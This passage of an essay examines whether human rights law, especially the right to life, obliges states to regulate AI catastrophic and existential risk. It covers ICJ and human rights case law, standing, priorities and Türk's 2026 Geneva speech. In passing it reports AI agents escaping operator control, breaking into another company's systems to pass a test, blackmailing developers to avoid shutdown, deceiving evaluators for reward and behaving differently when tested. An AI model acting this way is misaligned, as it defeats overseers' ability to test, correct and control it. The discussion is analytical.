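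The law has since moved somewhat closer to their position. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. According to Earth.Org's *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the judges treated precaution as a guiding principle that forms part of the applicable law. The text published by the United Nations places the precautionary approach under due diligence, within the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. But the opinion concerns a danger that scientists have measured for decades and that several treaties already cover, and the judges did not rule on new technologies in general.

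Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires a state to act or only permits it to. Permission alone could still help a country that imports AI. Trade judges have accepted that a government may rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists when it acts to protect health, so a Kenyan ministry that restricted a foreign model could defend its decision without first proving the model dangerous.

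Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability is unknown. That is a fair reply to anyone who opposes all regulation in advance. But the duty to protect life also covers malaria, and a rule that delayed a malaria vaccine would lead to more deaths.

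### How foreseeable must the danger be?

Courts have applied tests of varying strictness to decide whether human rights law covers a risk. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. In 1997, it rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that its operation put them in specific and imminent danger. A claim based on the risk of extinction from AI would fail both tests today.

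The court has been less strict about dangerous activities and natural hazards. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Experts had warned of the danger two years before, though nobody could have predicted the day it would happen. The case supports acting on warnings, but methane was a well-understood hazard, and the court ruled after the deaths had occurred.

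Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered rising seas that might threaten islanders' lives in 10 to 15 years. The case shows that the committee can examine a threat that is not imminent. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. It did find that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to private and family life and to their culture.

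Governments' own statements make it easier to argue that AI dangers are foreseeable. In 2023, a White House update of the US plan for AI research listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among its long-term concerns. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also makes it hard for officials to claim they could not have imagined AI agents acting outside their operators' control.

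If a court found that a model might foreseeably help someone kill thousands of people, the government would have to license and supervise the developer. The court would not have to decide whether extinction is foreseeable. The case for regulation is therefore stronger when it starts from smaller catastrophes, and many of the same safeguards would also reduce the risk of extinction.

### People abroad and people not yet born

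Most of the people an American AI model could harm live outside the United States. The Human Rights Committee says states must regulate activities on their territory, including companies' activities, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. This would cover someone in Malawi put at risk by a model trained in California, if the link was direct enough.

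The United States, whose government matters most for frontier AI, has long rejected the view that its human rights duties extend to people abroad. That view has respectable support, but international courts are divided on it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage that its activities cause abroad, while *Caution and Silence*, an article on the climate opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), describes the ICJ as more careful about human rights duties across borders.

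The rights of future people are even less settled. The committee mentions the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, and the questions governments put to the ICJ referred to both, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). The judges treated fairness between generations as a guiding principle, according to Just Security's *ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion*. Such a principle helps a court interpret a state's duties, but it does not allow anyone to bring a claim today on behalf of a person born in 2100.

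Extinction is also harder than climate change to treat as a violation of future people's rights, because it would prevent those people from existing. A child born into a flooded country in 2100 can be wronged, but if everyone dies in 2050, that child is never born, and it is hard to say whose right anyone violated. Some philosophers still think preventing future lives is a terrible loss, but that is a claim about value more than about rights.

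The legal argument does not need to rely on the rights of future people, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. Their rights would matter more to the argument in a disaster that left survivors, such as a lasting disease or a dictatorship that nobody could remove.

### Who could bring a case?

A person can complain to the Human Rights Committee only about a state that has accepted its individual complaints procedure. The United States has not accepted it, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Individuals therefore cannot bring complaints against the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power. The United States has agreed that other states may complain about it, but a government would have to be willing to antagonise Washington to do so. The committee can also only make recommendations.

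The European Court of Human Rights can bind its member states, including Britain and France, where important AI companies work. In a 2024 climate case, it let an association of older Swiss women sue on its members' behalf but refused to hear the individual women who had joined the case. A similar association might challenge a European government for failing to supervise AI, but it could not sue California's developers there.

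States might also bring claims against one another. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the ICJ regards the duty to prevent serious climate harm as owed to the international community as a whole, which would let a country bring a claim without being specially injured. If judges extended this reasoning to AI, Malawi could in principle sue. It would still need the other state's consent to the court's jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent.

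The most realistic route is another advisory opinion. Vanuatu led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to put climate questions to the ICJ. Southern countries have a majority in the Assembly and could use it to ask the court what states must do about AI that might endanger life on a large scale. The opinion would not be binding, but national courts and legislators could cite it.

### Food aid and a one-in-a-thousand disaster

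Even with a clear legal duty, a government would still have to decide which danger to deal with first. Suppose a faulty computer system in an imaginary country is certain to deprive 40,000 eligible households of food aid for a year. If each household has five members and losing food aid would kill one person in 1,000, about 200 of the 200,000 people affected would die. The government also faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year.

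| Way of ranking | Lost food aid | Possible attack | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 200 | 10,000 | Attack |
| Severity | Hunger for 200,000 people, some of whom die | Death for 10 million people | Attack |
| Enforceable remedy | A court can order the state to restore the aid | Nobody has an injury to bring to court | Food aid |

Counting expected deaths ranks the attack above the loss of food aid, unless losing the aid kills one person in 20. This ranking depends on the 1-in-1,000 estimate, but that estimate would have to be 50 times too high for the two harms to cause equal expected deaths.

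Severity gives the same order, because under the UN's test the attack is graver, reaches more people and is harder to put right. Severity alone does not favour harms that are happening now, although advocates sometimes assume that a test based on human rights will. If anything, it favours catastrophe too much, because it leaves out probability. An attack with a one-in-a-billion chance would still rank above the food aid, although its expected toll would be a hundredth of one death.

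The availability of a legal remedy is the only reason to put the food aid first, and it has little to do with how bad the harm is. The households exist, the state owes them food, and a judge can order it to pay. That gives a court good reason to hear their case at once, but it is a poor reason for a finance ministry to spend nothing on preventing the attack.

How much to spend depends on what the money would achieve. If restoring the food aid saves 200 lives, spending the same sum on prevention would have to cut the chance of an attack by 2 percent, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.98 in 1,000, to save as many expected lives. A larger cut would be needed to make up for the hunger as well. It may be impossible to know whether a particular programme would achieve that, whereas the effect of restoring the food is fairly certain.

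Rights also limit where the government may get the money. It could raise a tax or delay a motorway, but it could not withhold food money from families entitled to it just because security planning saves more lives.

### Human rights as limits on what AI may do

Some researchers would build respect for human rights into AI systems. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) are concerned that a capable system may carry out its task in a way nobody wanted. For example, a robot told to keep a house clean could do so by getting rid of the people who live there. Bajgar and Horenovsky would let owners choose a system's task but require every civilian system to respect the same limits while performing it.

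The limits would come from negative rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture, which protect people from interference. Fulfilling positive rights, which entitle people to things such as education or a pension, would mostly remain the state's job. Bajgar and Horenovsky chose negative rights because they expect more countries to agree on them. They used law partly because courts turn vague words into decisions about particular acts, and a machine can learn to predict those decisions. A plan would count as respecting human rights if a designated system of courts or commissions would judge that it did.

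Before acting, the AI would estimate the chance that its plan violated a right, multiply that chance by a penalty, and subtract the result from the reward it expected for completing its task. Suppose the largest reward it could earn is 100 points, and its designers want it to avoid any plan with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. They would divide 100 by 1/10,000 and set the penalty for a death at a million points. A plan with that risk then has an expected penalty of 100 points, which cancels even the largest reward. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty is 10 points, so the AI would accept the risk for a reward of more than 10. The designers could also block every plan above a fixed level of risk.

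The calculation works only if the reward has an upper limit, and not every goal has a natural one. The system also has to describe its plan in a form that a judge, or a program trained to imitate judges, can assess. Case law is useful for training but not enough on its own, since most defendants have been people, companies and governments, and older judgments reflect the prejudices of their time.

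A harder problem is that the system may cheat. If a plan is forbidden, it may look for the nearest one that the rules technically allow. It may also learn to deceive the judges, because their approval increases its reward. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest letting later judges, with better AI tools, revise earlier verdicts. They also suggest not carrying out some plans, chosen at random, so that judges could assess the predicted consequences without the system having had a chance to influence them. They accept that the problem remains unsolved. It looks more urgent now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems to get past a test.

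If the technical problems could be solved, the proposal would protect some people in this debate better than others. A social media feed barred from spreading threats to life might not have spread calls to kill Professor Meareg. But a welfare system could respect every negative right on the list and still deny Bismillah Bee her rice, because food aid is a positive right. Leaving out positive rights makes the proposal easier to agree on, but it excludes many of the rights that matter most to poor people.

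### Volker Türk's warning in Geneva

Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights and the UN's most senior human rights official, told governments on 7 September 2026 that he shared the concern of industry insiders that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity". He added that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*, UN transcript). He was opening a session of the UN Human Rights Council, the body that endorsed the Guiding Principles.

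Türk wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on "red lines". He also called for independent verification and closer security cooperation within the industry, and said he would write to AI companies urging them to reduce the risks. In the same passage he named more immediate harms, namely AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and the power of a "handful of men" over the technology. Elsewhere in the speech he condemned the reported killing of three Ukrainians by fully autonomous Russian drones and the use of digital surveillance for repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia.

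His emphasis had changed since February, when he spoke to UN News (2026) at the AI summit in New Delhi. One of the interview's main points was that inequity, bias and discrimination were the biggest human rights risk from the rapid expansion of AI. He did not withdraw that view in September, and he presented human rights as a way to deal with both kinds of danger. But he cited neither the right to life nor any legal duty when he warned of existential risk, so the speech gives Druzin and colleagues more political than legal support.

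A year before Türk demanded red lines, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). No such agreement existed when he spoke. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but those bans do not limit what a system may be capable of.

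Direct responses to Türk's speech from rights groups and safety researchers are hard to find, but both had positions on what he asked for. The speech fits fairly well with the MAP-AI letter, published less than a month later, because Türk warned of existential risk while still addressing present harms. It fits less well with Access Now's earlier dismissal of "science fiction risks". Many safety researchers would welcome independent verification, since they already worry that models behave differently when they detect a test.

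The Human Rights Council cannot bind states or companies. Any red lines would depend above all on the United States and China, and the US government opposed Türk's reappointment in July, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).
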